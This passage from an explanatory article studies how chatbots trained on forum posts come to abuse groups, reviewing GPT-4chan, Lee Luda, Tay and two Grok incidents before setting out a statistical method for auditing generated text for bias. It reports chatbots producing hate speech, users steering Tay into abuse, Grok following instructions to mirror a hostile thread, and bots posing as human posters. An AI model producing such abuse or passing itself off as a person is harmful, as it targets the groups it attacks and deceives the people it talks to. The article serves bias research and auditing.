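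These causes can all lead to the same offensive reply, but they need different fixes. Cleaning the training data won't help much if the chatbot is imitating a post it just received. The table shows how far each cause seems to explain five incidents.

| Incident | Training on posts or messages | Users steering the chatbot | Instructions or live text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Main cause | Not needed | Probably contributed |
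| Lee Luda, 2021 | Main cause | Possible | No sign of it |
| Tay, 2016 | Possible | Main cause, according to Microsoft | Unknown |
| Grok, July 2025 | Possible | Contributed | Main cause, according to xAI |
| Grok, March 2026 | Unknown | Users asked for abuse | Unknown |

### GPT-4chan

The incident closest to Wald and Pfahler's experiment was deliberate. According to The Gradient, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a video about the model GPT-4chan in June 2022. Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J, a model from the makers of GPT-Neo, on posts from /pol/, 4chan's politics board, where many users frequently express racist, antisemitic, anti-Muslim, misogynist and anti-LGBT views. *Automated Trolling*, a University of Pittsburgh case study, puts the dataset at more than 134 million posts.

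As one would expect from its training data, the model used racial slurs and joined in antisemitic threads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). Kilcher publicized this behavior, calling the model "good, in a terrible sense". Kilcher also deployed it on /pol/ through bots that posed as people. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that they wrote over 30,000 posts in 48 hours.

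Fine-tuning is clearly the main cause here, but this case doesn't isolate its effect, because the bots were replying inside /pol/ threads and so their prompts were full of /pol/ posts too. GPT-J without fine-tuning would probably also have continued a racist thread in a racist way, since models of this kind tend to continue in whatever style they are given. To find out how much the fine-tuning added, someone would have had to run plain GPT-J on the same threads.

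Kilcher, posting as ykilcher on the model's Hugging Face page, *gpt-4chan*, defended the model by challenging a critic to name a harm it could cause that GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" could not. This is a fair point about attribution but a weaker argument for releasing the model, since a model that produces abuse without special prompting makes abuse much easier to generate in bulk.

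*The Strange Saga of GPT-4chan* notes one published comparison with GPT-J, in which the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers. The test does not measure how the two models write about Jewish people or Muslims.

Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich led a public condemnation of the project, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*, and Hugging Face disabled access to the model. Others have since repeated the idea more cautiously. For *Yotsuba*, frzr-labs trained a newer model, Qwen 2.5, on over two million /pol/ threads and offers it only to approved researchers, institutions and safety teams.

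### Lee Luda

Lee Luda, a chatbot from the South Korean company Scatter Lab, had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. In January 2021, users complained that it used racist, homophobic and ableist language. The country's privacy regulator gave the best account of the chatbot's data, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021) summarizes the regulator's findings.

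Scatter Lab had trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion private KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 people, collected through two of its own apps. It also built a database of 100 million messages by women in their twenties, from which Luda selected its replies.

Luda selected its replies from messages that women had written, whereas every community model in the earlier experiments composed its own. If Luda answered a question about lesbians with a hostile remark, a woman had once sent that remark to somebody. She may have meant it or been joking, and she may have been talking about something else entirely. The selection algorithm then matched it to a stranger's question. The hostile words came from users' messages, but the algorithm's matching could have partly caused the hostility toward a particular group.

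Users may also have provoked some of these replies, but Luda could only send messages already in its database. This should make such a system easier to repair than a text generator, because the company can check every possible reply in advance and delete the bad ones. It would still need a very good filter, since one that missed a single message in 100,000 would leave 1,000 in a database of that size. Filtering also can't remove every message that is harmless by itself but offensive as an answer to a particular question.

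The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law, mostly because users had not properly consented to this use of their messages. It did not investigate where the hostility came from. The company promised to carry out the corrective measures, and its published response also dealt only with personal data. Some users later brought a class action on the same issue. A Seoul court ruled in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

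### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft had trained it on anonymized public data, according to Fortune (2016), and intended it to get smarter as more people talked to it. Tay also recorded its conversations so that it could adapt its speech to each user.

Motherboard reported that Microsoft's chatbot Tay was posting racist tweets, denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler less than 24 hours after its release. The tweets were public, so exposing them took no investigation. Microsoft suspended the account and apologized. In a statement to eWeek, quoted in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

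eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive tweets of its own. The parroted tweets aren't evidence about its training, since any program that repeats what people type will repeat a slur. Tay's own tweets are harder to explain, but it may have been drawing on earlier messages in the conversation or on its original training data.

The chatbot may also have learned from its chats. If so, the users who attacked it were in effect writing its fine-tuning data, and it makes little sense to separate training from steering. Abbas and colleagues deliberately produced something similar by mixing a few dozen racist exchanges into ordinary training examples. Microsoft spoke of a "vulnerability", which could refer to any of these possibilities.

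In Microsoft's apology for Tay, its research head, Peter Lee, pointed out that the company's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had never faced this kind of abuse. XiaoIce had talked with 15 million people, according to Fortune. This supports the view that the users made the difference, but only weakly, because the two chatbots also differed in language, platform and presumably training data.

### Grok in July 2025

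Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X. According to its help page, X may share public posts with xAI to train and fine-tune Grok, and Grok can also search posts while answering. Thurrott reported in 2024 that, according to X, Grok's pretraining had not included X data, although X had begun using public posts for further training. X does this by default, and users have been able to opt out since July 2024, according to the FDPIC, Switzerland's data protection regulator.

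On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprovoked. xAI paused the replies that evening. It later attributed them to old instructions rather than fine-tuning, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, an update the night before had mistakenly restored the instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. They included telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

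According to xAI, these lines caused Grok to prioritize matching the thread over its own values, so it reinforced any hate speech already in the thread. The company found the lines by ablation, which means removing one part of a system at a time to see whether the problem goes away. It then deleted the old code, reorganized the system and published the new system prompt.

xAI is the only company in these five cases that reported an ablation, which is the right kind of test. But an ablation can show that an instruction was necessary without showing that it was sufficient. A different model might have responded to "reflect the tone" in an antisemitic thread by being curt or sarcastic. Grok's output also depended on its weights, which training on X posts may have influenced. xAI's statement did not include figures for how often the abuse occurred with and without each instruction.

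Musk offered two other explanations. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts the blame on users. In a later post, which News From The States quotes, he wrote that his team had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming from the foundation model, the general model underlying the chatbot. If Musk was right, at least part of the problem was in the model's weights, but it could have come from either pretraining or fine-tuning on X posts.

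The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because xAI changed several things within a few days. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI deliberately added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. According to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had also quietly launched a new model, Grok 4, and thought a real fix would probably require retraining. The article also includes a statement from xAI that it was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted. That block could have stopped the abuse even if the instructions had not caused it.

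Members of Congress asked xAI what it had altered in Grok's parameters, training data and fine-tuning, according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025). In a reply that Jewish Insider obtained, the company called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and blamed an unintended update.

The letter from Congress also cited Grok's explanation that "Elon's recent tweaks" had changed its behavior. This is poor evidence, because a chatbot has no special access to the history of its own code, and Grok could have taken the phrase from users speculating about the cause.

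Fine-tuning cannot explain a later response from Grok, which came from live web text. During the incident, Grok had given itself a nickname based on Hitler's name, and the nickname became a meme. Within days, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the meme and answered with the nickname. xAI described this in MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* and changed the prompts.

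### Grok in March 2026

Eight months later, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments about subjects of their choice. Harris (2026) reports in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* that Sky News analyzed the public replies and found racist, profane abuse of Islam and Hinduism. Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 of them. When an account with the branding of the Glasgow football club Celtic asked Grok not to hold back about Celtic's rivals, Rangers, Grok blamed Rangers for a fatal disaster at their own stadium.

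In this case, users asked Grok for abuse and got it, but why it complied is less clear. Its training may have made it too likely to comply, or its instructions may have encouraged it to, and posts from X may have supplied some of the content. X did not explain. Its representative Wifredo Fernández told a parliamentary hearing that there had been "some unacceptable generated responses" and that engineers were investigating, according to the transcript in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026).

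X deleted the posts that Sky News had flagged, and Grok stopped answering some requests for vulgar comments. In May, X promised the UK's communications regulator stronger protections against illegal hate and terrorist content, and quarterly performance data for a year (Ofcom, 2026). The data will cover X's handling of illegal content, so it probably won't show how often Grok writes abuse.

Grok generated a defense of the posts about Liverpool, arguing that football fans are not a protected group under hate speech law. Researchers' lists of groups also tend to leave out football fans, and tests using Wald and Pfahler's 15 groups would not have revealed this problem. Case reports are useful partly because the public thinks of targets missing from these lists.

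### Abusive replies without a total

A few verified posts can prove that a released chatbot can abuse a group in public, but not how often it does so. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. If 100 of those tweets were abusive, the rate was about 0.1%, and if 10,000 were, it was above 10%. Newspapers could have published the same screenshots in either case, because people share the worst examples they can find.

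Case reports are an even poorer guide to differences in how a chatbot treats groups, because users choose which groups to ask about. Suppose a chatbot gives an abusive answer to 10% of hostile requests about any religion. If it receives 900 such requests about Muslims and 100 about Christians, it will write 90 abusive replies about Muslims and 10 about Christians, even though it treats the two groups alike. Case reports can also hide a real difference, if a model is much more hostile to a group that few people ask about.

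A lack of reported incidents doesn't show that a model is safe either. These five came to light because the chatbots had large audiences or, in Kilcher's case, because the developer made a video. Hawkins and colleagues found that the toxicity of publicly shared model variants is hard to predict from their descriptions, and most of these variants will never have enough users for anyone to report on them.

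## How to audit generated text for group bias

Before releasing a model fine-tuned on forum posts, a developer needs to know whether it portrays comparable groups unequally and whether the fine-tuning is the cause. Small choices in the test can change both answers, so it is best to make those choices before seeing any scores. The table lists the steps in order, each with a sign that it has gone wrong.

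| Step | Choice | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What the model is for, which groups to compare, how large a gap would matter | Someone picks the groups after seeing the scores |
| 2. Prompts | Many prompts and several names for each group | One prompt or name accounts for most of the gap |
| 3. Generation | The fine-tuned model, its base and a control model, with the same prompts and settings | The control model's gap changes as much as the community model's |
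| 4. Scoring | At least two tools and a sample rated by people | The tools differ on which group fares worse |
| 5. Masking | A second scoring with the groups' names hidden | The gap disappears |
| 6. Statistics | Gaps and changes in gaps, with intervals | The interval includes both zero and gaps that would matter |
| 7. Records | All replies, settings and versions | Rescoring the same replies gives different numbers |

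### Purpose and groups

The test should resemble the model's intended use. Multiple-choice questions about stereotypes are quick to score, but the results are a poor guide to bias in free text. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) compared models' bias when answering questions about ambiguous situations with their bias when writing about the same situations. The two scores were unrelated in English and slightly negatively related in Korean.

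Measured bias also depends on whether a prompt names one group or two. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested models both ways on the same material. One set paired gender stereotypes from Reddit with their opposites. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete preference), Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.75 when it had to choose between the two and about 0.13 when it judged each separately. The difference disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to work out the right answer.

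Forcing a model to choose between groups can turn a slight leaning into a definite answer, which helps reveal a hidden preference but is a poor way to estimate how often users will encounter it. Audits of most community models should start with prompts about one group at a time, then test direct comparisons separately if users are likely to ask for them.

The list of groups should include those the forum argues about, even ones that standard lists usually omit, such as football fans. The auditor should also decide in advance how large a gap between groups would matter, because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, generated text can easily produce differences that are statistically significant but too small to be important. The auditor might, for instance, set the threshold at two extra abusive replies per hundred, which also requires deciding whose judgment of abuse counts.

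### Prompts

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) showed in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* how much a verdict on bias can depend on the set-up. They had GPT-2 and GPT-3 continue sentence openings about women and men, then divided the average score for women by the average for men, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Some openings came from *BOLD* (2021), a collection of 23,679 prompts taken from Wikipedia articles, and others were fixed templates such as "The woman is the most". These are some of the ratios for GPT-3. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words.

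| Prompts | Temperature | Length in tokens | Detoxify | Perspective | VADER | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.0 | 10 | 1.83 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| Wikipedia | 0.6 | 30 | 1.61 | 0.83 | 1.27 | 1.04 |
| Templates | 1.0 | 10 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Templates | 0.6 | 30 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 1.07 | 0.98 |

In the first row, text about women is 83% more toxic than text about men according to Detoxify and 15% less toxic according to Perspective. With the templates, both tools rated text about women as more toxic. Akyürek and colleagues generated only five continuations per prompt and reported no uncertainty intervals, so chance may explain some of these differences.

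Ratios also make small differences look large. In GPT-2's ten-token continuations, average toxicity was 18 times as high for Sikhism as for Hinduism, but with 40 tokens it was only 3.8 times as high. Hinduism's average was probably close to zero. Averages of 0.018 and 0.001, for example, have a ratio of 18 but differ by only 0.017. Differences are safer to report, especially for sentiment scores, where a ratio may not make sense because scores can be negative.

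Templates change only the group's name, whereas Wikipedia openings also differ in the rest of the sentence, so a gap between groups may come from the articles. But templates such as "The woman is the most" don't resemble what people write on forums. A reasonable compromise is to take openings from forum posts that the model did not train on and swap the groups' names in them.

Several later studies examined how much the wording of a prompt matters. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six models associated with physical traits such as long hair. Small changes, such as asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word", moved on average about half of the probability from one pronoun to another, usually away from "he" and toward "they". They suspect that models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test of bias, but the shift may also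 occur because asking for a gendered pronoun is a different question from asking for a word.

*BiAxisBias* (2026) is a stricter test because all its wordings had the same meaning. With three different wordings, 10.5% of the models' choices changed at least once, compared with 6.3% when the researchers repeated one wording three times. Changing the wording therefore added about four percentage points to the existing variation. Across five wordings, each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed mostly the same.

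In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), however, two models rated places on subjects such as how intelligent the residents are, and their bias did not depend on the original wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies to rigid scoring that missed correct answers in unexpected words. On balance, an auditor should use several wordings and report the gap for each, but need not assume that any rewording will overturn the result.

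The names of the groups also need to be chosen carefully. Wald and Pfahler used "Christians" and "Christianity" for one religion and "Muslim", "Muslims" and "Islam" for the other. Half of the Christian terms refer to the religion instead of its followers, compared with a third of the Muslim terms, which matters because people often write more harshly about a doctrine than about its followers. It would be better to match each name with an equivalent and report results for people and religions separately.

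### Generation

The community model, its base model and a model trained on a control corpus should receive the same prompts in the same format. The control corpus should match the forum's posts in size and general style, and the control model should be trained in the same way as the community model. Ideally, the auditor trains each of these two models at least three times, with the posts in a different order each time, because generating more text from a single model can't show how much its bias depends on chance in training.

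Length and temperature can affect the result as much as the prompts do. When GPT-2 continued the Wikipedia openings, the ratio of its toxicity for women to its toxicity for men rose from 1.07 with ten tokens to 1.43 with 50. At ten tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reversed which gender had the higher toxicity. No setting is reliably the fairest. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested four models that write programs and found no single temperature that minimized bias in all of them. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) found that bias scores also varied across 24 combinations of settings in diffusion language models, which fill in blocks of text gradually instead of writing one word after another.

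The main test should use the same sampling settings as the released model, with one or two others as a check. A model that insults a group in 20% of its replies to a prompt at those settings may never do so at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word. Hawkins and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the model give the same answer every time, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because this changes the behavior under study.

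An auditor should also count the replies that have to be left out. *Beyond Model Weights* reports how often each model failed to answer in the required format, since its bias scores cover only the other answers. For chatbots, refusals are the bigger problem. If a base model refuses 40% of the prompts about Muslims and 5% of those about Christians, its polite refusals pull the average for Muslims toward neutral and can hide hostility in the remaining replies. The audit should therefore report the refusal rate for each group.

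### Scoring

Scoring tools are most useful together when they make different mistakes. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured sentiment with Google's online service, a fine-tuned BERT model, and a simple count of opinion words. The word count gives a text a score of p / (p + n), where p and n are its numbers of positive and negative opinion words, or 0.5 if it has none. On a standard test it was right only 69.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% for BERT. But it has learned no associations with the names of groups, so a gap between groups that appears with all three tools is unlikely to come from such associations alone.

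If sentiment tools give conflicting results, there may be a mistake in the set-up. For GPT-2, Akyürek and colleagues found a slight advantage for women with VADER (1.03) and a slight disadvantage with the neural network DistilBERT (0.94). But the version of DistilBERT they link to was trained to answer questions, not to judge sentiment, so its scores may mean little. Running each tool on 20 obviously positive and negative sentences would reveal such a mistake in minutes.

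An LLM judge can be one tool in an audit, but typos can mislead it. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four judges which of two people a text favored, if either, then asked again after adding typos to about 30% of the words. Across 3,822 texts, Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict from "neither" to one of the people 240 times, and from one of the people to "neither" twice. For GPT-5.4, the counts were 30 and 24. With typos, slang and missing punctuation combined, the four judges together changed from "neither" to one of the people 102 times on religion and 39 times on gender.

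Ryu and colleagues did not test toxicity ratings or check whether the new verdicts matched a stereotype. Still, a community model that has learned to write like forum users may look more biased than its base model only because its replies contain more typos. An auditor can test for this by adding typos to some of the base model's replies and scoring them again.

People should rate a random sample of replies about each group without knowing which model wrote them. For each reply, they should judge whether it is hostile and, if so, whether the hostility is aimed at the group in the prompt. In an example from Akyürek and colleagues, GPT-2 made a bride the victim of a violent crime. The toxicity classifier Detoxify scored the text at 0.98, though it contains no contempt for women in general.

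The sample has to be large enough to estimate the tool's errors for each group separately. If a tool wrongly flags about 10% of harmless replies, estimating that rate to within four percentage points requires roughly 220 harmless replies per group. Scores from Huang and colleagues' three tools correlated at 0.67 to 0.79 with human judgments of 100 sentences, but these overall figures don't show the errors for each group.

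### Masking the names

Models often repeat a group's name from the prompt, and the name alone can change the sentiment or toxicity score. Akyürek and colleagues scored the prompt together with its continuation, so the scored text always included the name. An auditor should score only the continuation, then replace every group's name in it with the same placeholder and score it again.

If a gap disappears after the names are masked, it came mostly from how the tool scores the names. If the gap stays about the same, the names don't explain it. Reporting results both with and without masking is best, because masking can also hide real hostility.

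### The change in the gap

The gap in a fine-tuned model includes whatever gap the base model already had. To estimate what fine-tuning added, one subtracts the base model's gap:

change in gap = (fine-tuned A − fine-tuned B) − (base A − base B)

Here A and B are a model's average scores for two groups. For the sentiment of ChristianChat's replies about Christians (A) and Muslims (B), this gives

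(0.316 − 0.080) − (0.300 − 0.170) = 0.236 − 0.130 = +0.106

The plus sign means the scores shift in favor of Christians. For the model trained on the Muslim forum Ummah, the same calculation gives 0.031 − 0.130 = −0.099, a shift of almost the same size in favor of Muslims.

Toxicity scores provide a second check. Detoxify's average score for replies about Muslims rose from 0.035 in the base model to 0.061 in ChristianChat, while the average for replies about Christians went from 0.022 to 0.023. The gap grew from 0.013 to 0.038, so both tools show a shift against Muslims. The change in the gap alone would not show that almost all of the shift came from the replies about Muslims.

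An auditor who has a control model can use its two averages instead of the base model's. The result excludes changes that training on any forum posts would have caused. If the control model's gap also grew by 0.10, the community's particular attitudes would explain very little of the 0.106 increase.

### How large a gap could be chance

If s is the standard deviation of the scores, and nA and nB are the numbers of replies about the two groups, the 95% margin of error for a gap is

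1.96 × s × √(1/nA + 1/nB)

Wald and Pfahler do not report standard deviations, but 0.5 is plausible for VADER scores, which run from −1 to 1. With six templates and 50 replies to each prompt, their two names for Christians give at most 600 replies, and their three names for Muslims give at most 900. With those maximum counts, the 95% margin of error for the difference in mean scores is 1.96 × 0.5 × √(1/600 + 1/900), or about 0.05.

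WallStreetBets had a gap of 0.007, so its interval runs from about −0.045 to 0.059 and includes zero. ChristianChat had a gap of 0.236, and its interval runs from 0.18 to 0.29, far from zero. A change in gap combines four averages instead of two, which raises the margin to about 0.07. ChristianChat's change of 0.106 still exceeds this margin.

These margins are too small, however. The 91 names and six templates could form 546 prompts, but Wald and Pfahler used only 266. If they also used only about half of the possible prompts about Christians and Muslims, the margin for a gap rises from 0.05 to about 0.07.

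### Replies to the same prompt

The formula also assumes that the replies are independent, but 50 replies to one prompt are not. "What is your opinion on Islam?" invites criticism every time, while "My friends are Muslims" probably leads to friendlier replies. More replies to these two prompts give a better estimate of each prompt's average, but they cannot show how the model would reply to other prompts.

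Let m be the number of replies per prompt and ρ the correlation between replies to the same prompt, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they all have the same score. The margin then grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 50 replies per prompt, even a weak correlation makes a large difference. The table assumes the maximum of 600 and 900 replies.

| ρ | Factor | Margin for a gap | Margin for a change in gap |
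|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ChristianChat's gap of 0.236 exceeds the margin in every row, but its change in gap of 0.106 exceeds the margin only in the first. The last column somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both models answered nearly the same prompts. A prompt that invites criticism lowers both models' scores, so part of its effect cancels out in the subtraction. Miller recommends comparing models prompt by prompt for this reason. The evidence that ChristianChat favors Christians is strong, but the evidence that the forum widened the gap is only suggestive, because the published averages don't show how much would cancel out.

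Factors of this size occur in practice. In one reading test that Miller analyzed, with many questions about each passage, the correct margin of error was about three times the naive one. Ryu and colleagues had a similar problem because their 3,822 texts came from only 42 questions, so they counted results by question. For Llama under the combined noise, changes toward taking a side outnumbered the opposite changes in 41 of the 42 questions, so a few odd questions could not have produced the result.

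An auditor does not need to know ρ to calculate a correct interval. Resampling by prompt takes it into account automatically:

1. For each group, draw prompts at random from the list, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as in the original list.
2. Take all the replies to each drawn prompt, counting them twice if the prompt came up twice, and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval.

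If prompts for the two groups differ only in the name, the auditor should draw them in pairs. To calculate an interval for the change in the gap between groups from one model to the other, the auditor should use the same drawn prompts for both models in each round. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for these comparisons.

Resampling works poorly with only a dozen prompts per group, and generating more replies to the same prompts doesn't help much. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1, a margin of 0.05 requires about 91 prompts per group with 50 replies each, or 4,550 replies per group. With 146 prompts per group, ten replies each are enough, or 1,460 replies per group.

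### Equal averages, unequal extremes

Two groups can have the same average toxicity score and still receive very different treatment. Suppose all 100 replies about northerners score 0.10. Of the 100 replies about southerners, 90 score 0.01 and ten score 0.91. Both averages are 0.10, but only the replies about southerners include serious abuse.

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions of scores. For any cutoff between 0 and 1, one can calculate the share of each group's replies that score above it. Their measure, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the average difference between these shares over all cutoffs:

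distance = average over all cutoffs c of |share of A above c − share of B above c|

In the example, 100% of the northerners' replies score above any cutoff between 0.01 and 0.10, compared with 10% of the southerners'. For cutoffs between 0.10 and 0.91, the shares are 0% for northerners and 10% for southerners. The distance is therefore 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.1, or about 0.16. For comparison, Huang and colleagues had GPT-2 write 1,000 continuations about a friend who was a baker and 1,000 about one who was an accountant. The distance between their sentiment scores was 0.13, and the continuations about the accountant were more negative.

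The distance doesn't depend on a cutoff, so it is harder for an auditor to get a convenient answer by choosing one. But it doesn't show which group fares worse, and it is almost never exactly zero, even for two batches of replies to the same prompt. To estimate the distance chance alone would produce, an auditor can randomly swap the group labels within matched pairs of prompts, recalculate the distance, and repeat many times.

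Reporting the worst continuations separately is also worthwhile. Akyürek and colleagues generated 20 continuations for each prompt about Americans of different backgrounds. The average toxicity of the most toxic continuation for each prompt was 1.32 times as high for Hispanic and Latino Americans as for European Americans. For the ten most toxic, the ratio was 1.05.

A model can also reach a distance of zero by ignoring the groups. Huang and colleagues trained models to write with similar sentiment about different occupations. In a model trained on news, one of the strongest versions of this training cut the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation from 9.9% to 1.8%. A sudden improvement in fairness is therefore a reason to check whether the model still writes about the group.

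Score distributions can't show differences in subject matter, such as a habit of discussing women's looks. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) proposes a method that breaks long replies into individual claims and tests whether these differ more between groups than within a group. Someone still has to read the replies, because not every such difference is bias. For example, replies about Muslims will naturally mention mosques more often than replies about Christians do.

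### Testing many groups at once

Wald and Pfahler's 15 groups form 16 pairs within their five categories. With seven models, that makes 112 comparisons for each score. If no model had any bias and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, five or six would look significant on average.

The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, but it misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which the researchers behind *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) used for their comparisons, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that count as significant. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

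p ≤ 0.05 × (its rank) / (number of comparisons)

Suppose the 16 comparisons for one model have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.03, with the others above 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets the limit for each at its rank times 0.05/16. The first four limits are therefore 0.0031, 0.0063, 0.0094 and 0.0125. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so that result and the two before it count as significant. Using 0.05/16 as the limit for every comparison would have left only the first.

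A result that isn't significant does not prove that a model is fair. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes issuing a "certificate of fairness" when the intervals for the groups' disparities contain zero. Under this rule, a model is more likely to pass an audit with few replies than one with many, because the intervals are wider. WallStreetBets would pass for Christians and Muslims, though its interval includes gaps of almost 0.06. It makes more sense to require that the whole interval lie within the limits chosen at the start.

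Subgroups defined by several traits, such as older Black women, are harder to audit because each one adds more comparisons and needs its own sample of human ratings. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the extreme scarcity of data about such subgroups. Scarcity is less of a problem in an audit of generated text, because the auditor can have the language model write as many replies about them as needed.

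### Records

Scoring tools change and disappear, as Hartmann and colleagues document for Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026. An audit should therefore keep every reply, not just the averages, so others can rescore them with a different tool. It should also record the exact versions of the models and tools, the prompts, the generation settings and the dates.

An LLM judge's instructions are part of the scoring tool, because rewording them can change its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test in which two judges received the same instructions in different words, and the response that a judge preferred in most trials changed in 5 of 20 cases. To detect such changes, the auditor can score the same few hundred texts in every audit. If their scores differ from those of the previous audit, the tool has changed, and the auditor should rescore the old replies before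 comparing the models.

### Auditing the posts instead

Wald and Pfahler suggest checking a forum's posts for bias, before a developer has trained a model, by fine-tuning one on the posts and testing it. This avoids having to work out which group each post is about, and the model can pick up associations that extend beyond a single sentence. They also suggest using the method to find the most biased parts of a larger dataset, but this requires a separate training run for each part and can't identify individual biased posts.

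The alternative is to have a classifier label each post. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection*, tested this on 46,781 English texts from twelve datasets. The models had to detect bias and identify which of nine characteristics it targeted, such as religion or disability. They found small models fine-tuned for the task promising. The guard model Llama Guard 3 missed 44% of the biased texts when given no examples, and wrongly flagged 18% of the unbiased ones.

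With those error rates, Llama Guard's flags would be much less reliable on a forum where few posts are biased. About 70% of the benchmark texts were biased. If only 2% of a forum's posts were, Llama Guard would flag about 19% of all posts, and only about 6 in every 100 flagged posts would be biased. Llama Guard also took about 0.3 seconds per text, so labeling ChristianChat's 2.4 million pairs one at a time would take nearly nine days.

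The small fine-tuned models are a better choice, but Majumdar and colleagues still found that they performed unevenly across characteristics and sometimes missed bias involving several characteristics at once. A dataset may therefore seem more hostile to Muslims than to disabled people because the classifier is better at recognizing hostility to Muslims. As with generated text, people need to check a sample for each group.

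Direct labeling is better for finding and removing particular posts, but it does not replace testing the finished model. A developer with enough time should do both, because if a group fares badly in the model's output but not in the posts, the cause is probably something other than the forum.

### A template for reporting results

The right-hand column uses ChristianChat as an example. "To add" marks what an audit would need beyond the published results.

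| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Use of the model | Research on a Christian forum |
| Groups and names | Christians (2 names), Muslims (3 names) |
| Smallest gap that matters | To add |
| Prompts | 6 templates, one group per prompt |
| Replies | 50 per prompt, 25 to 50 words each |
| Refused or unusable replies, by group | To add |
| Models | ChristianChat and GPT-Neo 1.3B, one training run; control model to add |
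| Average sentiment (VADER) | Christians 0.316, Muslims 0.080 |
| Average toxicity (Detoxify) | Christians 0.023, Muslims 0.061 |
| Sentiment gap | 0.236 (margin about 0.05 if replies were independent) |
| Change in sentiment gap | +0.106 (margin about 0.07 if replies were independent) |
| Intervals resampled by prompt | To add |
| Distance between distributions | To add |
| Gap with names masked | To add |
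| Human ratings and tool errors, by group | To add |
| Number of comparisons | 112 for each score |
| Versions, settings, dates and stored replies | To add |
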